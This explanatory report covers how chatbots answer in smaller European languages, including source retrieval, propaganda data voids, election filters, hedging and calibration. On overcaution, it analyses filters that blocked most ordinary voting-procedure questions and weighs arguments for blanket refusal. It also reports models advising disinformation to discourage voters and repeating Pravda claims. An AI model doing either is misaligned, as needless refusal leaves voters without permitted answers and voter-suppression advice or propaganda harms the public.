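Scores on *ECLeKTic* have improved. In February 2025, the best model answered 41.6% of questions correctly in both the source language and the other language. Later that year, Piratla and colleagues measured 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5. The two teams may have judged answers slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain a rise of almost ten points.

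The improvement need not mean that knowledge passes more easily between languages, because a model that learns more facts in the source language will also get more of them right in both languages. Goldman and colleagues found that larger Qwen 2.5 models kept answering more questions correctly in both languages, while the transfer score hardly rose beyond 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

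The *INCLUDE-2.0* results support the same conclusion. On questions about a particular place or its rules, the published averages imply a consistency of about 80% for GPT-5.5 and 59% for the older Llama 3.1 70B. But greater accuracy alone raises consistency. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, GPT-5.5 would still reach 58% and Llama 38%. Both models exceed these baselines by a little over 20 points, so the newer model's advantage is mainly that it knows more, and its knowledge isn't clearly better connected across languages. Romanou and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that larger open models have a smaller gap between English and other languages.

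Studies disagree about whether models hallucinate, meaning they make invented or unsupported statements, more often in small languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared English, German, Danish and Icelandic in five open models and found the highest rates in Icelandic. With the smallest model, up to 60% of answers contained at least one hallucination. But *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), which covered 30 languages and six families of open models, found no link between a language's presence on the web and the rate of hallucination after adjusting for answer length. Both studies relied on automatic detectors, which may work less well in some languages, and neither included the large commercial models that most people use.

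The evidence that local facts remain difficult is stronger. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the leading commercial models were on average 14.5 points less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a place, even when the question was in the local language. The drop for open models was almost the same, at 14.4 points, though many of them already scored close to chance, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

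Tests translated from English can miss this weakness. EuroEval, a public leaderboard for 18 European languages, includes a machine-translated American knowledge test among its Icelandic tasks, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026). A model can do well on that task without knowing anything about Iceland. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that a leading model's score in a language could change by up to 22 points depending on whether the questions were translated or written locally.

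## Which sources a chatbot finds in each language

A web search can fill gaps in a model's knowledge only if it finds the right page, which depends partly on the language of the search.

### From the query to the answer

If the chatbot answers the voter in Munich by searching in Hungarian, its query can include *levélszavazás*, the Hungarian word for postal voting, and match official pages directly. An English query will mostly match pages written for foreigners.

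Many search systems compare meanings as well as words. An embedding model converts the query and each passage in the index into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the passage's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) ÷ (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²))

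The closer the cosine is to 1, the higher the passage ranks. Ideally, a Hungarian sentence and its English translation would have the same vector, but the vectors usually still differ slightly by language. Suppose each vector had only three numbers, two for the meaning and a third that is positive for Hungarian and negative for English. If the voter's query is (2, 2, 1), an English page with the same meaning is (2, 2, −1), and its cosine with the query is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. A Hungarian page on a related subject, such as voting away from home within Hungary, might be (2, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.95, so it ranks higher even though it answers a different question. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one represents the language.

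The system passes only the best-ranked passages to the model, so passages below the cut-off have no effect on the answer. In experiments by Park, Kim and colleagues (*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, 2026), the search step picked 50 passages, a second program reordered them and the model received the top five. Companies don't publish these details for their chatbots.

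If the question is in Hungarian and the passages are in English, the model has to translate as well as answer. The English term "registered address" could become *lakóhely* (permanent residence) or *tartózkodási hely* (temporary residence), which Hungarian law distinguishes. *MLAIRE* (2026) compared English passages with passages of the same meaning in the language of the question. Models consistently gave better answers when the passages were in the user's language, and were much more likely to reply in that language.

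### The Hungarian source study

The Hungarian part of the *AI Information Map*, by the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), is one of the largest studies of the sources chatbots use in a smaller European language. Researchers put 20 questions in Hungarian and English to the free versions of ten products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Grok, Mistral Vibe and Google's AI Overviews. Some questions were broad, such as what the main political issues were. Others were posed as if by someone with a problem, such as a voter abroad or a family relying on public health care.

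The team reworded each question in about 8,000 ways and sent the requests through 30 internet addresses inside and outside Hungary. It archived about 320,000 answers between June 2025 and April 2026, then ran a round of checks in June and July 2026. Most of the products will have changed models during that time, so the results average over several versions.

The published percentages come from a much smaller coded sample of 5,621 records. In 4,435 of these, a chatbot used or cited a source for its answer, and in the other 1,186 it recommended a source or warned against one. The sample covers 400 answers, which is enough for one answer per chatbot, question and language. The percentages are therefore less precise than readers might expect from the size of the archive.

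| Source | Share of citations, asked in Hungarian | Share of citations, asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian-language newsrooms | 20.3% | 3.7% |
| English-language outlets covering Hungary | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| EU institutions | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Reuters | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Hungarian-language newsrooms' share of citations was more than five times as large when the question was in Hungarian. The shares of the government portal and the statistics office also rose roughly fivefold. The increase in official sources matters more to voters and benefit claimants, because they need an official rule more often than a news report.

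Questions asked in Hungarian didn't lead mainly to Hungarian newsrooms. The EU's institutions were the most cited source in both languages, though MJRC counted all their websites as one source. On the economy and public services, they supplied 9.2% of citations in English and 4.9% in Hungarian. The statistics office and Pénzcentrum, a personal finance site, followed in Hungarian with 3.9% each.

Few individual sources appeared in both English and Hungarian. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), a study of product searches, measures such overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of sources found in both languages divided by the number found in either. MJRC's published counts imply 854 sources in English, 1,106 in Hungarian and 1,806 altogether, so about 154 appeared in both, an overlap of 9%. Language explains only part of the low overlap. The average source appeared between two and three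 times in the sample, and asking the same question twice in Hungarian would probably also bring up many new sources.

The sources differed more between chatbots than between languages. ChatGPT took 16.2% of its citations from EU institutions and 14.5% from Reuters, while Google's AI Overviews cited the Hungarian news site Telex more than any other source, at 4.3%. Mistral Vibe named the widest range of sources, 518, but gave links for only 12.1% of the sources it named. Altogether, 24 answers contained no links, and 17 of those were in Hungarian.

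MJRC found that language changes the sources a chatbot cites, but it did not measure whether the answers were accurate. A Hungarian newspaper isn't necessarily more reliable than Reuters, and local sources can be partisan. On political questions in Hungarian, 3.4% of citations went to the website of the Tisza Party, which won the April 2026 election. Someone would have to check the same answers against verified facts to find out whether Hungarian users got better ones.

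### English or the language of the question

Retrieval systems often return English documents for questions in other languages. This may be because they favour English or because the answers are more often in English documents. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) proposed a score for this preference, based on how much a passage's rank changes when it is translated into the query's language. Park, Kim and colleagues found that the score largely reflected which language the evidence was in. In their test data, English Wikipedia contained the passage with the answer for 73% of queries and German Wikipedia for about 1%.

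They therefore used a regression to predict each score from such factors as the amount of text in a language, the location of the answers and the number of questions about a particular region. The corrected score is:

corrected score = raw score − predicted score + average raw score

The table gives the results for queries in four European languages. A higher score means a stronger preference for documents in that language.

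| Language of the query | Raw score, own language / English | Corrected score, own language / English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 43.7 / 47.8 | 40.1 / 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 / 47.3 | 39.1 / 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 / 47.4 | 38.2 / 40.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 / 47.2 | 46.1 / 40.6 |

Park and colleagues conclude that retrieval systems fundamentally favour documents in the language of the query. Their results for Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese support this, but for French, Italian and Spanish the correction reduced the preference for English without reversing it. The experiment included no smaller European language.

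Language can also affect which retrieved documents a model uses. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open models several documents and a statement that one of them supported, then checked whether each model cited the right document. They changed the language of the supporting document and left the rest in English. For English questions, Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% when it was in French and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. Across the six models, accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points for French and 24 for Swahili. It would probably fall more for Estonian or Welsh documents than for French ones, since the drop was generally larger for languages with less text.

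The preference changed with the language of the question. For questions in eight other languages, 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language had their highest accuracy when the right document was in the language of the question and the others were in English. The difference in language between the documents seems to have helped, because models usually did less well when all the documents were in the language of the question.

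A further experiment, again with English questions, used one relevant and one irrelevant document. Accuracy fell whenever the relevant document was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English. A chatbot that searches in English for an Estonian municipality's rule could therefore find the municipality's Estonian-language page and still rely on an irrelevant English one.

Results for commercial chatbots are more encouraging. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with web search, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Accuracy in French, Russian, Turkish and Arabic was around 90%, within 2.4 percentage points of English. Hindi was much lower, at 79%, although it has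 hundreds of millions of speakers.

Most errors came from the search for sources. In 38.8% of wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 32.7% it had used a source on the right subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models used English sources that gave 10% to 12%.

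English sources do not necessarily make answers less accurate overall. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together supplied 5.4% of citations and the most-cited Russian outlet 2.2%, yet accuracy was close to that in English. The test conditions were favourable because search engines index the BBC well. In tests on a separate day, accuracy was also 16 to 17 points lower when the models had to answer without a list of options.

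### When there is no good page to find

Ranking pages by similarity always produces a top result, even if no page answers the question. Researchers call a topic a data void when reliable information on it is scarce and poor sources dominate the search results. A topic can be well covered in one language and a data void in another.

The page a chatbot finds may be out of date. An authority may update a rule in its main language but leave a translated summary unchanged for years. For example, a search in Russian could return a guide to Estonia's local elections from before Russian citizens lost the right to vote in 2025, even though the current law is available in Estonian.

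Publishers can widen the gap by blocking AI companies from their websites. The BBC does this, which Suzgun and colleagues suggest is one reason GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. In a language with only a few newsrooms, a block by one publisher can remove much of the reliable coverage available to a chatbot.

Other pages are produced in bulk. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, copies articles from Russian media and Telegram channels and publishes them in many languages, often in poor machine translation. Some of its sites have posted up to 650 articles an hour. It has launched sites in official and minority languages, especially around elections, according to CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*.

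In January 2025, Russian sources claimed that a missile attack on an aviation school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 pilot, which Denmark's defence minister denied. That April, fact-checkers from four Nordic countries asked three chatbots in Danish whether a Dane had died in the attack. Microsoft Copilot answered "yes" and cited only the Danish Pravda site, according to Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025). In Swedish, Copilot also confirmed the death, but cited a Romanian news story based on unconfirmed reports. ChatGPT replied in Danish that the information was conflicting.

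The death was a minor story with few sources. On better-known subjects, such as who started the war in Ukraine, the chatbots mostly recognised the propaganda in all four Nordic languages. An English-language audit from the same month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a similar pattern. Only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly always on questions about details the mainstream press hadn't covered.

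Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. When they repeated it, Mistral presented the claim as true 48% of the time and Claude 28%. These rates apply only to such data voids, because the researchers chose questions that target them. In a small test, blocking 191 known sites removed them almost entirely from Claude's search results but made no clear difference to how often the answers agreed with the claim.

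Chatbots don't always cite more propaganda in smaller languages. For *Experiment* (2025), Re:Baltica asked five chatbots four provocative questions in Latvian and Russian. Grok cited 25 propaganda sources, mostly in reply to the Russian questions. There is far more text online in Russian than in Latvian, but Russian state media produce a good deal of it. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found little difference among five large languages, with sources linked to the Russian state appearing in 9 to 12 of every 60 results.

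### Searching in a second language

Searching in English helps when the answer is mainly available in English. Park and colleagues found that translating German questions into English raised the share of questions with the right passage in the first 50 results, from 21.6% to 26.4%. The answers didn't always improve. Scores for overlap with the reference answer rose from 53.5 to 55.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 63.8 to 60.7 with Qwen3-235B. These were general knowledge questions, which suit an English search far better than a question about a German housing allowance would.

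Some answers are missing from English sources. In the same study, about a fifth of the questions about a particular region or culture had their evidence only in the local-language Wikipedia. The share was 17% for German and 25% for Russian, though these figures are probably based on few questions. Queries that kept the original wording and added terms in other languages got better results in the study than plain translations into English.

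Searching in the user's own language can also return information about the wrong country. Finland's Swedish speakers share a language with Sweden, a much larger neighbour, and both countries use the word *föräldrapenning* for parental allowance. If a user in Finland asks about it in Swedish, the search may well return Sweden's rules. The answer would be fluent and cite an official page, so the user would have little reason to suspect a mistake. Hungarian speakers in Slovakia and Romania face the same risk.

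*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested mental health questions in June and July 2026. For questions in Spanish, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview most often pointed to the US government's Spanish-language pages. One of the three questions asked for crisis resources, and an American helpline is of little use to someone in Madrid. Most of the researchers work in Boston, so an American internet address may have influenced the results.

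A chatbot searching in English can also find information for the wrong country, because so many English pages about benefits describe British or American ones. Naming the country in the query makes this mistake less likely.

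## Refusals and hedging in different languages

Even when its search results include the right page, a chatbot may refuse to answer or add so many warnings that the reader can't tell whether to rely on the answer. How often this happens can depend on the language of the question. Refusals prevent right answers as well as wrong ones, so a difference in refusal rates between languages is harder to judge than a difference in error rates.

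### Filters and trained refusals

An election filter is separate from the model. The simplest kind checks for words on a list, such as "election" or the name of a party. A more flexible kind uses a classifier, a smaller program that estimates how likely a text is to concern an election. The filter blocks the answer when that estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more election questions but also blocks a larger number of harmless ones.

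In a trained refusal, the model itself writes the reply. Post-training has made it likely to decline that kind of question. The wording varies between attempts, and the model may decline only part of the question or answer when the user rephrases it. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call filtering "active" moderation and changes to the model "passive" moderation.

Testers can often tell from outside whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model itself. In 2024, Copilot's filter always gave the same reply: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results." The web page's code also put this text in a different element from ordinary answers. Testers can also send the question through the developer interface, or API, which reaches the model without the consumer product. If the refusal disappears there, it probably came from a filter.

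Refusals triggered by filters and refusals learned in training can both vary by language, though for different reasons. A word list works only in the languages it was written for, and it has to include every form of a word. The Latvian for "elections", *vēlēšanas*, can also appear as *vēlēšanu*, *vēlēšanām* or *vēlēšanās*. A classifier handles such variation better, but it may miss questions in languages that were rare in its training examples. Trained refusals can partly transfer between languages, as knowledge does.

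### Copilot's filter in ten languages

Google announced limits on Gemini's answers about US elections in December 2023 and had extended them to elections worldwide by March 2024, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). Gemini replied to election questions that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine* reported that Google applied the limits to its other generative products later that year, including the AI Overviews in its search results.

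Microsoft added a similar filter to Copilot in May 2024, just after AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur showed that chatbots would help plan dishonest campaigns. When asked how to discourage Dutch people from voting in the European election, Copilot had recommended spreading false information through anonymous channels, with slogans such as "the EU wants to ban our cheese".

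*Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, describes how AI Forensics and its partners tested the new filters that July. They wrote 100 prompts in English, 50 about the European Parliament election held in June and 50 about the coming US presidential election. Some prompts had settled answers, such as how often European elections take place, while others had no factual answer, such as who the most honest candidate was. The team translated the prompts into nine other languages with Google Translate, and native speakers checked the translations. On 17 and 18 July, an automated system put each prompt to Copilot twice in each language, using internet addresses in the Netherlands, which produced 100 answers per language for each election.

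| Language | Blocked, EU election | Blocked, US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% or 93% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | about 20% |
| Dutch | 28% | not given |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Swedish | 20–30% | about 50% |
| Greek | 23% | about 20% |

The two accounts of the test give different English rates for the EU election. The original report gives 90%, while the later book chapter by Stanusch and colleagues gives 93% in its main results but 90% when it compares them with a retest. With 100 answers per language, the difference is only three answers. The published total of 502 blocked answers out of 1,000 is compatible with either figure.

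The gap between English and Greek is far too large to be due to chance. Even if the second run added no information, so that only 50 answers counted, the 95% intervals would be 79% to 96% for English (using the lower figure) and 14% to 36% for Greek.

The amount of text in a language doesn't explain the pattern. German has far more text on the web than Polish, yet Copilot blocked 28% of the German prompts about the EU election and 80% of the Polish ones. Grammar doesn't explain it either, since Polish nouns have many endings, while Dutch is closely related to English. Romanian's block rate ranked near the bottom for the EU election but fourth for the US one. Some of this change may come from the prompts, because 30 of the 50 differed between the elections. But the rates also diverged on the 20 that were nearly identical. In Italian, Copilot blocked 95% of these for the EU election and only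 half for the US one.

The exact wording strongly affected whether Copilot blocked a prompt. In a further experiment, the team took ten prompts per election in five languages and changed only the name of the election. Copilot blocked 81% of prompts with "European parliamentary" elections and 62% of those with "Euro" elections. In Dutch, it blocked 39% of the prompts about Europe and 74% of those about the United States. The filter apparently relied heavily on particular expressions and seems to have covered American elections more thoroughly. Copilot might therefore have blocked a Greek voter's naturally phrased questions more or less often than it blocked the translated prompts.

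The experiment by Romano and colleagues recorded only whether Copilot blocked a prompt, not whether the answers it gave were accurate. They treat the low blocking rates outside English as a failure to protect users, which would be right if those answers were mostly wrong or harmful. But Greek speakers may have received more misinformation than English speakers, more correct information, or both. English speakers also haven't always met the most refusals, since Bing Chat evaded French questions more often than English ones in the 2023 audit.

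Gemini's filter was much more consistent. The researchers entered ten prompts per election by hand in English, German, Polish, Dutch and Romanian, and Gemini blocked 98 of the 100 with a stock reply in the language of the question. The two exceptions were German requests for the latest election news, which Gemini answered with mostly irrelevant links to YouTube Music. The report later compares this 98% with 50% for Copilot "on the same English prompts". That must be a mistake, because 50% was Copilot's average across all ten languages.

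ChatGPT had no election filter and answered most of the same 100 prompts in detail. It wrongly stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, although several do, including Belgium and Luxembourg. Gemini blocked that question, so its users avoided the error but had to look elsewhere for the answer.

About three months later, the researchers retested the 50 EU prompts on Copilot by hand, in only four languages. Copilot now blocked 30% of the prompts in English, down from 90%, and 28% in Polish, down from 80%. These drops almost closed the gap with Dutch and Romanian, where it blocked roughly 30%. Stanusch and colleagues discovered the change by chance and criticise companies for explaining so little about such decisions. Copilot may have blocked fewer prompts partly because the European election was several months past, and the switch from automated to manual testing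 may also have had some effect.

Refusals also complicate research on political bias. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked Copilot and GPT-4o neutral questions before the 2024 European election, in the main languages of Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. They describe both products as more cautious than search engines and prone to refusal. They had to exclude the refusals when measuring which parties the answers mentioned. If a chatbot refuses different questions in Polish and Portuguese, the remaining answers are not directly comparable.

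### The German state elections of 2024

AlgorithmWatch's 2024 studies checked the accuracy of answers, but only in German. They covered the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September and in Brandenburg three weeks later. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) reported the first results, based on 107,021 answers to 512 prompts. By the end of September the collection had grown to 598,717 answers to 817 prompts, on topics ranging from voting dates to candidates' positions.

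Unlike the 2023 audit's codebook, which classed any answer with a disclaimer as evasive, the coding put answers with a cautionary statement in a "caution" category and allowed them to count as accurate too. The "refusal" category included replies such as "I don't have information about this person", which may be the best possible answer about an obscure candidate.

The team could automate its questions to the Copilot chatbot directly. Google and OpenAI had technical barriers against this, so the team tested Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through their APIs. Google objected that people normally use Gemini through its app or website. It said it couldn't reproduce the answers there and that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in Google's own tests. Microsoft replied that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results and that the company was monitoring the elections. OpenAI didn't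 respond.

Google's objection is correct for the public chatbot, and AlgorithmWatch accepted that Gemini's filter was extremely effective in the browser. But other companies build services on the API, and their users were left without the filter. AI Forensics had found the same difference in July, when it sent ten English prompts to three Gemini and eight OpenAI models through their APIs and none triggered an election filter. Five of the 11 models suggested ways to discourage people from voting.

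Without its filter, Gemini gave inaccurate answers to 45% of the questions before the first two elections and 60% before the one in Brandenburg. The rate was about 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o. All three models often extrapolated from very little information. They invented names for the new party Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW) and merged the biographies of people who shared a candidate's name. These models answered from their training data in 2024, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of current products with web search.

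Copilot's filter improved after AlgorithmWatch reported its August findings to Microsoft, blocking about 80% of German questions, up from about 35%. Around the same time, the filter was becoming much less strict on European election questions in English, so Microsoft could evidently tighten it for one election while loosening it for another. A single blocking rate therefore can't describe the filter, even for one language and one month.

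Copilot's filter still covered election questions unevenly. It blocked about 80% of questions on voting procedures, which official websites usually answer clearly. For some kinds of prompt about parties or candidates, it blocked only 2%, although false stories about candidates can do lasting damage.

When Copilot answered, about 5% to 10% of its answers contained clear factual errors, and 93% included links, most of them to reliable sources. At these rates, out of 100 questions, the filter would block 80, and Copilot would answer 18 or 19 without a clear error and one or two wrongly. Without the filter, Copilot would probably have answered most of the 80 blocked questions correctly and a few wrongly. The exact split is unknown because the blocked questions covered different topics.

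### What the companies do in 2026

Most of the large chatbots now answer questions about elections. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered them, although the default Google search still left out AI content. By September, Google was adding polling places, registration deadlines and other official data to Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). The data come from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, an American non-profit.

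This announcement covered only the United States, but Google also produces AI summaries about votes in Europe. Before a Swiss referendum on limiting the population to ten million, AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich collected search results for 456 queries in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English from April to June 2026. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* reports that Google showed a summary for about half of the searches. Summaries appeared even in Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. The published account gives no rates by language, and no native speaker had checked the Romansh queries, so it can't show whether Romansh speakers received summaries as often as German speakers.

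In the same study, Bing provided AI summaries for around 80% of queries at first, but within days the rate had fallen almost to zero, and some of its results were now irrelevant pages in Chinese or Arabic. Microsoft had probably detected the automated queries, in which case the drop had nothing to do with the referendum. A tester could easily mistake a technical obstacle like this for a filter.

In the United States, ChatGPT draws on Democracy Works for registration rules and deadlines "across languages", according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It shows live results for the United States and Brazil. For elections elsewhere, it relies on web search and links to sources, so its answer to a question about registering to vote in Estonia depends on what the search finds.

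Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in Claude that directs American users to TurboVote, Democracy Works's voter information service, and plans for a similar banner in Brazil. Anthropic tested whether Claude follows its election policy with 300 legitimate and 300 harmful requests, and reports appropriate responses in 100% of cases for Opus 4.7 and 99.8% for Sonnet 4.6. On questions about the US midterms, Opus 4.7 ran a web search 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Anthropic published no breakdown by language for either test.

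Microsoft has kept more of its restrictions. In its report *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, Microsoft states that it limits AI answers on certain election-related content and uses blocklists and classifiers in its AI products. The measures apply to Bing and Copilot Search, and Microsoft lists them in its accounts of the Czech parliamentary and Irish presidential elections. It doesn't give the share of questions blocked in any language, so outsiders can't tell whether its filter now works the same way in Czech and English.

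With fewer filters, more errors reach users. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude after they began to answer questions about the US midterms, which found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated. Another American study collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products and found significant gaps between English and Spanish (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). If Spanish speakers in the United States get worse answers, speakers of Latvian or Welsh can hardly count on answers as good as those in English, though direct tests are needed to measure the gap.

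### Hedges and calibration

A chatbot can also express doubt while answering, as in "The deadline is probably 5 October, but check with the election office." Such a hedge is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help in this way because it appears under every answer. AlgorithmWatch considers generic advice to check the information an inadequate safeguard, since many people use chatbots because they want a quick answer.

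The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested how ChatGPT and Gemini responded to political questions during Hungary's 2026 election campaign. It warns that even indirect or qualified guidance can affect which options people consider. Such answers are also easy to misclassify. If a chatbot says it can't give voting advice and then gives some, an audit that looked only at the opening sentence would count the reply as a refusal.

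Researchers measure whether confidence matches accuracy with the calibration error. They sort answers into groups by the confidence the model expressed, then compare that confidence with the share of right answers in each group:

calibration error = (n₁ ÷ N) × |a₁ − s₁| + (n₂ ÷ N) × |a₂ − s₂| + …

Here N is the total number of answers, nᵢ the number in group i, aᵢ the share of those that are right and sᵢ their average stated confidence. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Suppose a chatbot answers the same 100 questions in English and Latvian and states the same confidence in both, with these invented results:

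| Stated confidence | Answers | Right in English | Right in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 42 (70%) |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 18 (45%) |

In English, the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5, or 5 percentage points. In Latvian, it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15, or 18 points. Confident answers in Latvian are wrong 30% of the time, twice as often as in English.

A model's confidence should have a low calibration error, but it must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but the user can't tell which answers to trust.

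A chatbot's confidence can be estimated from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, by asking it how sure it is, or by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree. These methods can give different results, and the user normally sees only the wording of the answer. If recall is less consistent in Latvian, as research on cross-lingual transfer suggests, a well-calibrated chatbot would also sound less certain in Latvian.

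*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared six model families in more than 100 languages and found that calibration errors were systematically higher outside English. The models' late middle layers gave a better indication of whether an answer was right than the final layer did. This suggests that some information about a model's uncertainty is lost before it produces an answer.

*MlingConf* (2025) found that confidence estimates were most reliable in English when the answer was the same everywhere, but for questions about a particular culture or region, they were more reliable in the language associated with it. A question about a Latvian housing benefit belongs to the second kind. Neither study tested election or benefit questions in commercial chatbots, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

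In *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou compared the wording of models' answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They found that models often used confident wording in all five languages, even when their answers were wrong. The models hedged most in Japanese and sounded most certain in German and Mandarin, which partly reflects how people use those languages.

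Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers often hedge to be polite. Making a chatbot hedge equally often in every language therefore wouldn't make users equally careful.

Hedges are difficult to count across languages. Estonian, for example, can express doubt with a verb ending, as in *tähtaeg olevat 5. oktoober* ("the deadline is said to be 5 October"). A tester who searched only for the Estonian equivalents of "perhaps" and "probably" would miss it.

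Two experiments in English show that the wording of a chatbot's answer can change how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, while wording that matched the model's confidence helped them judge accuracy better. In an earlier study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When it used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", they agreed with it less often and got more answers right. These results are a good reason to use specific hedges, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments with Estonian or Hungarian readers to learn which phrases work in those languages.

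### When a chatbot should decline

A simple scoring rule makes the choice between answering and refusing explicit. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer minus c, where c is the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a right answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × c

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and a refusal scores 0, answering is better than refusing when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposes stating such thresholds in tests, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing.

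If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and declining scores 0. A model should then answer only when its confidence is above 75%. At 85% confidence about a registration deadline in English, the expected score is 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.4, so the model should answer. At 65% confidence in Latvian, the expected score is 0.65 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.4, so the model should decline, and the Latvian speaker gets no answer even though the threshold is the same in both languages.

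The rule works only if the model is well calibrated. A model that states 85% confidence in its Latvian answers but is right only 65% of the time will answer when it should decline. The value of c also varies with the question. A wrong opening time may mean a second trip, while a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. If c is 9, the threshold rises to 90%, and the model shouldn't give the deadline in either language.

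An election filter ignores the model's confidence, but the rule can still help decide whether a filter is worthwhile. Gemini's 60% error rate through the API in September 2024 implies an average score of at most 0.4 − 0.6 × 3, or −1.4 per question, even if every other answer was right, so blocking every answer was clearly better. For GPT-4o, with 14% of answers inaccurate, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.44. Some of the remaining answers were refusals or incomplete, which lowers the score, but a complete block could easily have done more harm than good.

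Romano and colleagues argue that chatbots should avoid answering questions on sensitive topics such as elections, with equally strict safeguards in every language. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reported that Liberties, two years later, also called for "stronger safeguards" on election prompts after finding chatbots' guidance in Hungary unreliable and inconsistent. Their case is strongest for questions about whom to vote for and for rumours about candidates, where an error is hard to correct and an official answer often doesn't exist.

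The companies emphasise the risks of saying too little. Microsoft (2026) warns that over-moderation in search could significantly harm people's right to access information. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against a model in their tests of political bias, though he doubts that refusing is a sign of bias. All three companies have a commercial interest in answering, but their argument is especially strong for smaller languages. If a filter blocks Latvian questions because the model makes more errors in Latvian, it also blocks the many easy ones that the model would have answered correctly.

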